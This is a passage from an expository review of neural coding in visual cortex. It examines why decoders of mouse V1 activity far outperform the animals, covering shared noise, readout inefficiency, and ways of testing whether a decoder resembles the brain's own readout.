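Mice seem to discriminate orientations much less finely than a decoder of a recorded sample of their neurons, even though they have several hundred thousand neurons in V1 and a few per cent of the recorded neurons can carry nearly as much information as all of them. In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice looking at gratings, and used linear regression to estimate the orientation. The decoder's discrimination threshold was 0.35 degrees in V1 and 0.37 degrees in higher visual areas. It distinguished 45 degrees from 46 on 95 per cent of the test trials. In another laboratory's experiment, mice needed a difference of about 29 degrees.

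Neither the properties of the stimuli nor the animals' arousal explained the gap. Stringer and colleagues also found that when mice discriminated between stimuli in a task, trial-to-trial variation in V1 did not account for variation in their behaviour. Activity related to the behaviour arose instead in a network of non-sensory areas. They concluded that "downstream decoders", meaning the brain's own readout, limit what mice can discriminate, rather than noise in the visual cortex.

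### How large is the gap?

How much more precise the neurons are than the mouse depends on which mice are used for comparison, though the usual figure is almost 100 times. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues, 2021) lists behavioural thresholds from earlier studies that range from 6.6 degrees to between 30 and 40. Dividing these by the neural threshold of 0.35 degrees gives a gap of 19 to 114 times, but this is only a rough guide because the studies used different stimuli.

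The decoder also had an easier task than the mouse. One of Stringer's data sets contains only gratings between 43 and 47 degrees (later reanalysed in Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026, *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*). The gratings all had the same stripe width and stayed on the screen for three quarters of a second, with up to about 1,000 trials per degree. A decoder trained on these data only has to tell apart orientations in this narrow range, while a mouse has to cope with whatever it sees.

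Results from Kafashan and colleagues suggest that this kind of specialisation transfers badly. They identified the recorded neurons that best separated two directions of motion. About 30 per cent of the cells held 90 per cent of the information about that pair, but only about 55 per cent of the information about a neighbouring pair. A brain with a readout specialised for gratings near 45 degrees might therefore be worse at distinguishing other orientations.

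Kafashan and colleagues point out that mice may also lack the motivation to perform as well as they can. Stringer and colleagues suggest on their laboratory's web page that mice could use the precise signal as a first step in a different computation, even if they can't report it. The experiments show at most that the mice did not use the information for this judgement.

### How shared noise limits information

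The gap would be smaller if noise in V1 put a floor under the threshold that no number of neurons could lower. Whether it does depends on how the neurons share their noise. The linear Fisher information, described earlier, measures the best that a linear decoder can do:

I = **f**′ᵀΣ⁻¹**f**′

When **f**′ is measured per degree of tilt, 1/√I is the smallest standard deviation, in degrees, that an unbiased linear estimate can have, so it is a convenient measure of the threshold. If the noise is roughly Gaussian, a threshold defined by, say, 80 per cent correct answers is a fixed multiple of 1/√I.

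If the neurons' noise is independent, the information I is the sum of f′ᵢ²/σᵢ² over all neurons, where σᵢ² is the variance of neuron i. Each neuron adds a term, so on average the information grows in proportion to the number of neurons, N.

Shared noise can reduce or increase the information that a population of neurons carries. Suppose every neuron has a variance of 1 and every pair has a noise correlation of 0.1. If all the neurons raise their response by one unit per degree, the information is N/(0.9 + 0.1N), which never exceeds 10. If half of them raise their response and the other half lower it by the same amount, with the same correlations, the information is N/0.9, slightly more than independent neurons would give. This is because a decoder can subtract one half from the other and cancel the shared noise, as it did in the toy example with two neurons. *The geometry of information coding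 in correlated neural populations* (2021) makes the same general point, that the fine structure of correlations matters as well as their size, and cites recordings from retina and cortex in which specific structures improved the code.

In 2014 Moreno-Bote and colleagues proposed that only one kind of shared noise can stop information from growing. These are information-limiting correlations, in which the population fluctuates exactly as it would if the stimulus had changed. Moosavi and colleagues give the covariance in that case as

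Σ = Σ₀ + ε**f**′**f**′ᵀ

where Σ₀ is noise that a large enough population can average away, and ε is the variance of the fluctuation along **f**′, in squared degrees.

The effect on a decoder takes only a few steps to work out. An unbiased estimate must rise by one degree when the stimulus does, so its weights must satisfy **w**ᵀ**f**′ = 1. The variance of the estimate is then

**w**ᵀΣ**w** = **w**ᵀΣ₀**w** + ε(**w**ᵀ**f**′)² = **w**ᵀΣ₀**w** + ε

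The last term is ε for any choice of weights. The smallest value that **w**ᵀΣ₀**w** can take is 1/I₀, where I₀ is the information the population would have if Σ₀ were its only noise. So 1/I = 1/I₀ + ε, which rearranges to

I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

As I₀ grows, I approaches 1/ε and the threshold approaches √ε. For example, suppose that each neuron adds 0.01 units of information, so that I₀ = 0.01N, and that ε = 0.04:

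| Neurons (N) | I₀ | I | Threshold without the shared noise | Threshold with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 7.1 | 0.32° | 0.37° |
| 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 0.10° | 0.22° |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 24.4 | 0.03° | 0.20° |

With independent noise, a hundredfold increase in neurons cuts the threshold to a tenth. With the shared noise, the threshold falls by less than half, and even an infinite population would only reach 0.2 degrees.

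We should expect some noise of this kind because cortical neurons receive their input from a smaller population of neurons. As *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* notes, the cortex must inherit the noise in that input along with the signal. If a random fluctuation in the retina happens to resemble a tilt of 0.2 degrees, every V1 neuron will respond as if the line had tilted, and recording more of them will not remove the error.

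### Does information in visual cortex level off?

The information-limiting part of the covariance is hard to measure directly because it is usually much smaller than the correlations that don't limit information. Researchers therefore look at how information grows as they include more neurons.

Kafashan and colleagues recorded between 273 and 386 V1 neurons at a time in four mice, which watched faint gratings drift in one of eight directions. Information grew more slowly than the number of neurons. When they shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which destroys the shared noise but leaves each cell's own responses unchanged, the information grew in proportion to N. They then fitted the formula

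1/I = 1/(cN) + 1/I∞

which is the one derived above with I₀ = cN and ε = 1/I∞. If it's right, a plot of 1/I against 1/N should be a straight line, and the line should hit the vertical axis above zero if information has a limit. The plots were almost perfectly straight, and every line hit the axis above zero.

The fit also gives the number of neurons needed for 95 per cent of the limit, which is 19I∞/c. This came to tens of thousands, and Kafashan and colleagues give a conservative figure of about 48,000. Estimates of the total number of neurons in mouse V1 range from 283,000 to 655,500. The team also raised the contrast of the gratings from 10 to 25 per cent. The recorded information rose clearly in four sessions, and in three of those the estimated limit rose too. This suggests that the limit depends partly on how much information the eye supplies.

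Bartolo and colleagues recorded hundreds of neurons in monkey prefrontal cortex while the animals prepared eye movements in one of two directions. Information about the direction grew sublinearly with the number of neurons, and their estimate of the population size needed was comparable to Kafashan's. Rumyantsev and colleagues also reported in 2020 that information in mouse visual cortex levels off as more neurons are included.

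An information estimate can also plateau because the set of stimuli limits how much there is to learn. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, estimated how much information V1 neurons carry about which of 32 gratings a mouse was seeing. With about 600 neurons, the estimate came within 1 per cent of its maximum of 5 bits, which is all the information in a choice among 32 equally likely options. They assumed that noise was independent between neurons, so information-limiting correlations could not have caused the plateau. The percentage of correct answers has a similar ceiling, which is why Kafashan and colleagues used Fisher information instead.

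### Why the extrapolations disagree

Moosavi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Stringer's recordings, which contain 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice. They split the shared noise into independent patterns, the eigenvectors of Σ. Pattern i has variance λᵢ and makes an angle θᵢ with **f**′. The information is then

I = |**f**′|² Σᵢ cos²θᵢ / λᵢ

where the Σᵢ on the right means a sum over the patterns. The factor |**f**′|² grows in proportion to N. A pattern can therefore hold information back only if its variance also grows in proportion to N, and the whole population has a limit only if hardly any of the signal falls on the quieter patterns.

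In the mouse data, the largest patterns did grow in this way, and much of the signal lay along them. But enough of the signal lay along the quieter patterns for the information to keep growing. Moosavi and colleagues found that each pattern's alignment with the signal followed a power law in the pattern's variance, cos²θᵢ ∝ λᵢ^γ. A larger γ means that more of the signal lies along the noisiest patterns. Information has a limit if γ exceeds a critical value, which depends on how quickly the variances fall off from the largest pattern to the smallest. In one mouse, γ was 1.415 and the critical value was 1.859, which implies that information grows as N^0.517, or roughly as the square root of the number of neurons. After they corrected for the limited number of trials, γ averaged 1.26 across the five mice, against a critical value of 1.91, and was below the critical value in every mouse.

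Both sides accept the formula I = I₀/(1 + εI₀). Moosavi and colleagues even prove that if information levels off as one samples more neurons from a fixed population, the noise must include a component of the form Moreno-Bote and colleagues described. The two sides disagree about I₀. Kafashan and colleagues assume that it grows in proportion to the number of neurons, N, so a shortfall at larger N has to come from ε. But if I₀ grows more slowly than N, information can also grow more slowly than N without ever levelling off.

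The recorded range may not show whether information saturates in larger populations. Suppose, as an invented example, that information grows as √N, so that samples of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 neurons give 71, 100 and 141 units. A saturating curve drawn through the two end points gives 106 units at 10,000 neurons. This 6 per cent error is the largest anywhere in the range, and noisy data could easily hide it. At a million neurons, however, the square root gives 1,000 units and the saturating curve gives only 210.

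Kafashan and colleagues compared several assumptions about I₀, and growth in proportion to the number of neurons fitted their data best. But they recorded only a few hundred neurons per session, and they acknowledge that information could start growing steadily again in larger populations. They consider this unlikely but say that only recording every neuron could rule it out.

Moosavi and colleagues criticise the analysis by Rumyantsev and colleagues for a different reason, which is that it first compressed the activity into a small number of dimensions. When Moosavi and colleagues applied the same method to simulated neurons whose information had no limit, the information appeared to level off. This concern is plausible because, in Kafashan's data, the dimensions that held 90 per cent of the noise variance held only about 59 per cent of the information, so discarding the dimensions with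 little noise can discard a lot of signal.

The new analysis still extrapolates to very large populations by assuming that the same power laws continue to hold. In the mouse that Moosavi and colleagues describe in most detail, the estimate of γ comes from samples of 1,000 to 2,500 neurons, because estimating the covariance reliably takes many trials per neuron. The mice were also viewing the images passively, and Moosavi and colleagues accept that behaviour might change the small noise patterns on which the result depends. Information couldn't grow for ever in a real mouse, because V1 has a finite number of neurons and can't carry more information about the image than the retina supplies.

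It seems to me more important for the animal's performance how much information V1 contains at its actual size.

 

V1 contains far more information about orientation than the mouse's threshold of 29 degrees reveals, whether or not that information levels off as more neurons are added. If it grows as N^0.517, going from 20,000 neurons to 400,000 multiplies it by about 4.7 and cuts the decoder's threshold to a little under half. If it levels off, the threshold stays not far below 0.35 degrees.

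The dispute would matter if the limit were close to what mice can do, as it seemed to be in the smaller recordings. Kafashan and colleagues estimated limits that correspond to thresholds compatible with earlier behavioural reports, which would leave little lost information to explain. In *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups* (2021), a press release from Janelia, the research campus where Stringer's group works, Marius Pachitariu suggests that studies finding a closer match between neural and behavioural thresholds recorded fewer neurons. The stimuli also differed, since Kafashan's gratings were faint and moving. But adding neurons can't remove information, and a decoder that succeeds on held-out trials shows that the recorded activity contains at least the information needed for that performance. So for the gratings that Stringer and colleagues used, any limit must lie at or below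 the threshold their decoder reached.

### A readout that wastes information

Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, argue that much of the variability in behaviour comes from suboptimal inference, meaning that the brain combines its signals badly. Their simplest example is a politician who gets a weekly approval rating from each of two polling companies, one that asks 900 people and one that asks 100. The best estimate gives the two results weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but a politician who doesn't know the sample sizes might take the plain average. If the true rating is always 60 per cent, the weighted estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points from week to week, compared with about 2.6 for the plain average. Both estimates use the same poll results, and neither calculation adds noise.

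The penalty for using the wrong weights can be much larger. Beck and colleagues simulated two units that signaled which way a small patch of stripes leaned in slightly noisy images. One unit had the best possible weights, and the other had weights suited to stripes half as wide. When both were scaled to give the same average response, the mismatched unit's responses had a standard deviation 54 times larger.

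In a large population, even a slight error in the weights can lose most of the information. A readout with weights **w** extracts information equal to (**w**ᵀ**f**′)²/(**w**ᵀΣ**w**). In the population described earlier, the noise correlation is 0.1, and half the neurons raise their response while the other half lower it. The best readout gives the two halves equal and opposite weights, and extracts N/0.9. If a readout uses weights of 1.1 and −0.9 instead, the shared noise no longer quite cancels, and the readout extracts N/(0.909 + 0.001N). This can't exceed 1,000 however many neurons there are, even though the population has no information-limiting correlations. With 100,000 neurons, the best readout extracts about 111,000 units and the unbalanced one extracts 991, so the unbalanced readout's threshold is more than ten times as high.

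Beck and colleagues found the same effect in a model network that combined sight and sound to locate an object. With the right connections, the error approached the theoretical minimum as the network grew. When the connections gave too much weight to the less reliable sense, the error stayed above the minimum at every network size.

They think such mistakes are inevitable in most real tasks, because the world produces images and sounds in ways too complicated for a brain to model exactly. Even for a stimulus as simple as a single grating, the best weights are easy to find only with thousands of labelled trials. Kafashan and colleagues suspect that such approximations also occur before and within V1, and that they limit the information in V1 more than noise in the eye does.

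Bad weights and later noise would affect the relationship between V1 activity and the animal's choice differently. With bad weights, V1's fluctuations still reach the choice, so they should help to predict it. Researchers can test how far a readout is from optimal by comparing each neuron's link to the choice with the link an optimal readout would produce. If independent noise enters after V1, the variances add, and the animal's threshold is √(1/I + σ²), where 1/I is the variance from V1's noise and σ² is the variance of the later noise. With a threshold of 0.35 degrees in V1 and 29 degrees in behaviour, V1's noise would make up only about one part in 7,000 of the total variance. Stringer's finding that variation in V1 did not explain behaviour fits later noise better than bad weights, at least for the task in that study.

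Studies of people also suggest that much of the variability in their behaviour arises after sensory processing. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, compared many models of how people combine evidence with prior expectations. Participants' answers varied mainly because their estimates of the prior were noisy and their decision process was variable. According to a Drugowitsch Lab notice (2016), Wyart and colleagues traced most behavioural variability to inference, whereas earlier work attributed it to sensory noise or randomness in choosing an action. Neither study measured neurons, so they can't show where in the brain a mouse loses information about orientation.

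### Correlations that help the readout

So far, a better code has meant one from which an ideal decoder could extract more information, but the brain's readout may have other requirements. In *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, Koren and Panzeri (2026) review recordings from mouse cortex during perceptual decisions, including work by Valente and colleagues (2021). In these recordings, correlations between neurons reduced the information about the stimulus, yet they were stronger when the mice judged correctly than when they made mistakes.

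Koren and Panzeri suggest that correlated spikes are easier for later neurons to receive. A neuron adds up its inputs over only a short time, so it responds more strongly when several spikes arrive together. Suppose two cells each fire in one out of every ten short time windows, and a later neuron fires only if both do. If the cells are independent, both fire in one window out of 100, but if they always fire together, both fire in one out of ten. In the second case, the pair carries no more information than one cell alone, but the later neuron fires ten times as often. In the models Koren and Panzeri describe, stronger correlations between the inputs can increase the information in the later neuron's output while reducing the information in the inputs.

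A decoder applied to the inputs would then be less accurate in the brain state that supports better behaviour. Alternatively, attention or arousal might both strengthen correlations and improve performance, without the correlations themselves being useful. Comparing correct and incorrect trials can't rule this out, but it does show that an optimal decoder's accuracy can change in the opposite direction to the animal's.

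### When the animal beats the decoder

Single neurons can also be less accurate than the animal. The conference abstract *Dynamics of visual, vestibular, and decision signals in multisensory cortical areas* (Chiang, Haile and Fetsch, 2026) describes monkeys trained to judge the direction in which they were moving, using visual motion, physical motion or both, and to answer with an eye movement as soon as they were ready. The researchers recorded from MSTd and VPS, two cortical areas that combine these senses. Within the time the monkeys took to decide, single neurons had average thresholds of 55 to 90 degrees, about 18 times higher than the monkeys' own.

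On its own, a single-neuron threshold 18 times the monkey's isn't surprising, since an animal has many neurons to draw on. Thresholds fall with the square root of the number of neurons if their noise is independent and the readout is optimal, so about 320 (18²) such cells could match the monkey under those conditions. It is more informative that decoding from the whole recorded population was also relatively poor. The recordings comprised 440 units from two monkeys and 932 from one.

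The same neurons were more informative when the monkeys passively looked at a fixed point. Their thresholds were 2.5 times higher in this task, even after the researchers allowed for the shorter viewing time. Chiang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the evidence for quick decisions may come from elsewhere in the brain. The second is that the readout may rely on a small subset of the neurons, or on a brief period just before the monkey commits itself. If the second is right, a decoder that uses the right neurons at the right moment should do much better than one that weights the whole decision period equally.

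## Which decoders resemble a readout the brain could perform?

Anyone who treats a decoder as a model of the brain's readout has to guess which neurons matter, when, and what the next stage does with their activity. Researchers have proposed several ways to constrain these guesses. The weakest constraints limit what the decoder may compute, and the stronger ones compare its output with the animal's or person's behavior.

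### Weights, examples and time

Researchers most often limit decoders to weighted sums of neural activity, which a single neuron could plausibly compute. This rules out elaborate calculations on retinal activity, but very little when a neural population's activity spans many dimensions.

A linear decoder may also learn its weights in a way no brain could. The experimenter usually has hundreds of labelled trials and a program that uses all of them at once to find the best boundary. Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) trained object-recognition decoders this way in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates…*, but they also tried a much simpler method. To recognise cars, this method averages the neural responses to the training images of cars, then labels a new image by how well the response to it correlates with that average. It doesn't search for the best weights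 and has no settings to tune.

Another option is to limit the number of training examples, which excludes variables that a decoder can recover only after seeing thousands of labels. But a decoder that fails after ten examples might succeed if the experimenter recorded more neurons. Majaj and colleagues found that a decoder needs fewer training images per object to match human accuracy when it has more neurons. It's also unclear how many examples are fair. An adult has seen many cars, so a strict limit makes more sense for a task the animal has just learned.

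A third constraint is time, because a decoder can use millisecond differences between spikes that the neurons receiving them may be too slow to register. In their 2026 review, Panzeri and colleagues describe a direct measurement of this limit, in which experimenters electrically stimulated two nearby sites in a rat's cortex, either simultaneously or at slightly different times, and trained the rat to report the difference. Rats could detect gaps as short as 1 millisecond in somatosensory cortex, 3 in auditory cortex and 15 in visual cortex. A decoder of rat visual cortex that relies on 2-millisecond differences is therefore probably using information that the rat can't use.

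These figures show what a trained rat can do with artificial pulses, but the rat may not use such fine timing in other tasks. Panzeri and colleagues give the example of coarse textures, which a rat could tell apart by counting spikes over tens of milliseconds, even if its brain can also use precise timing.

### Patterns that another area follows

A decoder can satisfy all these limits and still rely on a pattern of activity that never affects the next area. Semedo and colleagues (2019) recorded from V1 and V2 simultaneously and looked for the V1 patterns that V2 activity follows. They called this set of patterns a communication subspace. To find it, they used trial-to-trial fluctuations in the responses (Simons Foundation, *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another*, 2019).

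The experimenter first subtracts each neuron's average response to the stimulus. Without this step, any two areas that respond to the same grating would appear to be connected. The remaining fluctuations go into two matrices, **S** for V1 and **R** for V2, with one column per neuron and one row per time point. Ordinary regression then finds a weight from every V1 neuron to every V2 neuron:

**B** = (**S**ᵀ**S**)⁻¹**S**ᵀ**R**

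The product **SB** is the best linear prediction of V2's fluctuations. The next step, reduced-rank regression, allows the prediction to use only m patterns of V1 activity. In the form given by *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics*, the restricted weights are

**B**ₘ = **BΓ**ₘ**Γ**ₘᵀ

The columns of **Γ**ₘ are the m patterns of V2 activity along which the predictions vary most, and the columns of **BΓ**ₘ are the matching sets of weights on the V1 neurons. The experimenter raises m from 1 until the predictions for held-out data stop improving, and that value of m is the dimension of the subspace.

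In the toy example with two neurons and two tilted lines, suppose the experimenter also records two later cells, whose responses fluctuate as 0.5 and 0.2 times r₁ + r₂. The regression gives four weights, but a single V1 pattern, the sum, predicts both cells perfectly, so m is 1. The decoder used the difference r₁ − r₂, on which the two stimuli were 4 spikes apart with a standard deviation of 1. They are also 4 spikes apart on the sum, but with a standard deviation of about 6. These later cells don't follow the difference, so a decoder restricted to the communication subspace would lose most of the information.

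Finding that only a few patterns of V1 activity predict V2 activity would mean little if V1 neurons predicted each other through equally few patterns, so researchers run the same analysis within V1. For example, *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model* analysed recordings of 111 V1 neurons and 37 V2 neurons from anaesthetised monkeys. It drew two random groups of 37 V1 neurons and compared one group with both the V2 neurons and the other V1 group.

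Semedo's thesis, *Inter-Area Communication in the Brain* (2018), reports that V2's fluctuations correlate with a small subset of V1's activity patterns, and that these differ from the largest fluctuations V1 neurons share. Researchers often reduce a recording to its largest patterns before decoding, which in V1 could discard much of the activity that correlates with V2 and keep much that doesn't. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (Wu, 2025) introduces a measure of how closely the patterns that relate one area to another align with the main patterns of activity, which would help an experimenter check for this.

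A communication subspace is only a statistical relationship, and a third source that drives both areas could produce it. In the 2022 study, the V1 neurons came from layers that supply about 95 per cent of the input to V2, which makes an outside source less likely. But V1 cells that the electrodes missed could still drive both the recorded V1 neurons and the recorded V2 neurons.

The method can also miss patterns that matter, because regression can't show whether V2 would respond to a pattern that hardly fluctuates while the stimulus is fixed. V1 also sends output to areas other than V2, and those areas may respond to different patterns. The thesis found that the interactions between V1 and V2 changed rapidly with the stimulus, so a subspace measured with one set of gratings may not apply to another. Even if the subspace is right, V2 may receive a pattern that plays no part in the animal's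 behaviour.

### A match across many tasks

Experimenters can observe the choices a readout leads to, but can't observe the readout directly. A decoder that works like the readout should do well and badly on the same tasks as the animal or person.

If a decoder matches people's accuracy on only one kind of stimulus, that is weak evidence that the brain performs a similar readout. Ritchie and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Philiastides and Sajda, in which the accuracy curve of a decoder trained on EEG (electrical activity recorded from the scalp) did not differ significantly from the participants' own. But nearly any visual signal gets worse as the picture gets harder to see, so many different signals could produce a similar curve.

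Majaj and colleagues set a much harder test. They made 5,760 images from 64 three-dimensional models, eight each of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. The objects appeared on unrelated backgrounds, and in most images they varied in position, size and angle. The 104 human participants saw each image for a tenth of a second and chose among eight answers, which were either the eight categories, eight particular cars or eight particular faces. Testing each answer at up to three levels of variation made 64 tests.

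They scored each test with d′, a standard measure of how well someone tells a target from everything else:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

d′ is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, after Z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so guessing gives a d′ of 0. People averaged a d′ of 3.46 on categories, 1.49 on cars and 0.50 on faces.

The neural data came from two monkeys that only had to keep looking at a dot while the images appeared. The researchers recorded from 168 sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and 128 sites in V4, an earlier one. They counted spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each image, averaged the counts over at least 28 repeats, trained linear decoders on some of the images and tested them on the rest. This gave 64 values of d′, which they compared with the human values using a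 rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the decoder and the people rank the tests by difficulty in the same order.

The median correlation between an individual person and the whole group was 0.929. Weighted sums of 128 IT sites matched the group about as well as an individual person did. Decoders based on V4, a simulated V1, the raw pixels and several computer-vision algorithms of the time did not match the group this well.

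V4 decoders did better than people on some easy tests, in which each object always had the same size and position, but much worse on tests with more variation. Adding neurons improves accuracy, but it could not correct this pattern. To check whether V4 decoders did badly only because each V4 cell responds to a small part of the visual field, the researchers used 32 tests with the objects kept at the centre of gaze. The correlation with human performance was 0.887 for an individual person, 0.868 for IT and −0.196 for V4, even though V4 decoders beat the pooled human score on 12 of those tests. V4 contained the information in those 12 cases, but a linear readout of it would make different mistakes from the ones people make.

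The 64 tests could not distinguish between different ways of reading IT. Spike counts in ten 10-millisecond windows matched human performance no better than one count over 100 milliseconds. Keeping the noise shared between sites made no difference, nor did using only face-selective sites for the tests with faces. Majaj and colleagues say their results don't rule out these more elaborate codes. Both the simple averaging decoder and the optimised one could match the human pattern, so the match doesn't identify the weights the brain uses.

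About 100 sites were enough to match the order of difficulty, but matching human accuracy would take an estimated 529. Majaj and colleagues doubled this number because most sites mix spikes from several cells, then multiplied it by about 60 because a person sees each image once, while the decoder used averages over repeats. This gives roughly 60,000 neurons, compared with some 10 million that send signals out of IT. They warn that shared noise could change the figure.

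The comparison also assumes that monkeys and people find the same tests hard, and it uses monkeys that weren't classifying anything. It uses average accuracy for each test, so a decoder could score as well as people on cars while getting different pictures of cars wrong than people do.

Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021), in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, combined an existing model of the link between IT and recognition with a model of how single IT neurons change with visual experience. They used the two models to predict how people's recognition would change after such experience, and report that the neural changes predicted the changes in behaviour. This is better evidence than a good fit to existing data, because the model linking neurons to behaviour existed before they applied it to learning.

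### A match on each trial

People make mistakes on only some trials, even when the picture is the same. If the brain bases a decision on an area's activity, that activity should tend to be misleading on trials when the person answers wrongly.

In 2007, Williams, Dang and Kanwisher used fMRI to test whether decoding was related to how well participants told shapes apart. A decoder could identify a shape's category from early visual cortex and from the lateral occipital complex, a later region involved in recognising objects. In the lateral occipital complex, decoding succeeded on correct trials and failed on incorrect ones. Early visual cortex showed no such difference.

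This is good evidence that what the decoder found in the lateral occipital complex was closer to the decision. Because early visual cortex still carried the category on incorrect trials, the participants can't have simply missed the picture. But the brain may still use the information in early visual cortex. A signal that is equally clear on every trial can't predict which trials will go wrong, even if the person needs it to do the task, as with the signal from the retina. Comparing correct and incorrect trials therefore helps to find where errors arise, which is only part of finding what the brain uses. An attention lapse could also weaken the lateral occipital pattern and separately cause the mistake.

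Reaction times give a finer measure than right and wrong answers. Ritchie and Carlson (2016) describe a "distance-to-bound" approach, which borrows from signal detection theory, a standard model of how people judge uncertain evidence. In that model, an observer compares a noisy quantity with a criterion, and judgements close to the criterion are harder and slower. A linear decoder makes the same kind of comparison, so the distance of a response **r** from its boundary should predict how long the person takes:

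distance = |**w**ᵀ**r** − θ| / |**w**|

Here θ is the threshold, and |**w**| is the length of the weight vector. In the toy example, the decoder's weights were (1, −1) and its threshold was 2. Two of the trials with stimulus B had spike counts of (10, 7) and (12, 7). Their distances from the boundary are 0.7 and 2.1, so an animal using this decoder should answer faster on the second. If the animal instead compared the sum of the two counts with a threshold of 22, the distances would be 3.5 and 2.1, and it should answer faster on the first. It should also get both trials wrong, since both sums are below the threshold. Reaction times can therefore distinguish between two readouts of the same activity.

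In two studies of people categorising objects, Carlson, Ritchie and their colleagues found that, as expected, people responded faster when the activity was farther from the boundary. One study used fMRI, and the other used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. However, some pictures are easier to make out than others. An easy picture might produce activity far from the boundary in several visual areas, including ones that play little part in the decision, and also get a quick answer.

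*Finding decodable information that is read out in behaviour* (Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson, 2018) combined decoding throughout the brain with an extension of signal detection theory. A decoder could recover an object's category throughout the visual brain, but the signals that predicted how people categorised objects were mainly in anterior ventral temporal cortex, towards the front of the brain's underside. The lack of a link to behaviour in the other areas can't show that the brain ignores the information there, for the same reason as in the study by Williams and colleagues.

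### Information about both the stimulus and the choice

Intersection information puts a number on this link. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *MINT*, a software toolbox for analysing neural information, define it as the amount of stimulus information in neural activity that informs behaviour. An invented example shows what it adds to decoding accuracy. An animal judges whether a stimulus is A or B while an experimenter records from two areas and decodes the stimulus from each. The numbers are the same for A and for B:

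| Out of 100 trials with each stimulus | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder right, animal right | 72 | 60 |
| Decoder right, animal wrong | 8 | 20 |
| Decoder wrong, animal right | 3 | 15 |
| Decoder wrong, animal wrong | 17 | 5 |

The decoder is right on 80 per cent of trials in each area, and the animal is right on 75 per cent. In area 1, the animal is right on 90 per cent of the trials that the decoder gets right, but only 15 per cent of those it gets wrong. In area 2, the animal is right on 75 per cent of trials whether or not the decoder is right.

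Panzeri and colleagues describe several ways to measure this. The simplest is the share of trials on which the decoder and the animal are both right, which is 72 per cent for area 1 and 60 per cent for area 2. Area 2's share is what we would expect if the decoder and the animal were right independently of each other, since their accuracies multiply to 0.6 (0.8 × 0.75).

Pica and colleagues gave a definition in terms of information theory. If S is the stimulus, R the neural response and C the choice, then

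II = min{SI(S : R, C), SI(C : R, S)}

SI(S : R, C) is the information about the stimulus that the response and the choice share, and SI(C : R, S) is the information about the choice that the response and the stimulus share. Intersection information can't exceed any of the three mutual informations, I(S;R), I(S;C) and I(R;C). In the example, where R is the decoder's answer and all errors are symmetric, it equals the smallest of the three.

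| Information in bits | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus and response, I(S;R) | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Stimulus and choice, I(S;C) | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Response and choice, I(R;C) | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Intersection information | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Area 1 could account for all the stimulus information in the animal's choices. Area 2 still measures 0.07 bits, although its errors are unrelated to the animal's, because the decoder and the animal are both usually right and so agree on 65 per cent of trials. To see how much of the measure comes from this agreement, an experimenter can pair each neural response with the choice from another trial of the same stimulus. This should leave the figure for area 2 unchanged and lower the figure for area 1 to about 0.07 bits.

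Real recordings have a limited number of trials, and Lorenz and colleagues warn that this gives estimates of information a systematic error, which can be as large as the true value. Their toolbox includes six methods for correcting it. They recommend estimating information directly from spike counts only for two or three neurons at most. For larger populations, the toolbox first reduces the activity to a few numbers, often with a decoder, so the result again depends partly on which decoder the experimenter chooses.

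Intersection information is useful for comparing different codes in the same neurons. Panzeri and colleagues cite work on the somatosensory cortex of animals judging textures, in which spike times measured to the millisecond carried much more intersection information than spike counts over tens of milliseconds. They also cite a study of somatosensory cortex that compared average performance instead and found that firing rates over tens of milliseconds matched behaviour better. The useful timescale may therefore depend on the task.

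### Selective readout in human parietal cortex

Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025) used the measure to study why people give less weight to evidence that contradicts a decision they have already made, in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*. They recorded MEG from 30 people who watched a series of 12 small discs at different angles and estimated the average angle of the source that the discs came from. Halfway through the series, participants either judged whether the source was to the left or right of a reference line, or saw a cue that gave the correct side 75 per cent of the time.

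The next two discs had more influence on the final estimate if they agreed with the earlier choice or cue. This could happen because the brain registers contradictory evidence less precisely, or because it registers that evidence equally well but uses it less. In an area of parietal cortex that processes visual positions, the researchers found no significant difference between the information about discs that agreed and the information about discs that did not. After a cue, the data were nearly five times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one, and after a choice they were nearly three times as likely. But intersection information was higher for the discs that agreed.

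Park and colleagues conclude that the bias arises in the readout. They suggest that when the disc contradicts the earlier judgement, the activity pattern carrying the disc's position lines up less well with the pattern that goes with the estimate. The effect was strongest in this part of parietal cortex, and people with more biased estimates also had a larger difference in intersection information.

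The equal stimulus information is stronger evidence than the difference in intersection information, which we would partly expect from the behaviour alone. In the invented example, if the animal's accuracy fell from 75 to 65 per cent, the intersection information in area 2 would fall from 0.07 to 0.02 bits, although area 2's errors would still be unrelated to the animal's. The same effect could contribute to the relationship across participants. Park and colleagues also note that they measured information separately for each component of the activity and averaged the results, so they can't exclude a difference in the information that the components carry jointly.

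Intersection information has been described as the most specific statistical measure of which signals matter for a task, but it is still correlational. It can't show whether the activity led to the choice or reflects a signal about the choice sent back from a later area.

### Information in the wrong format

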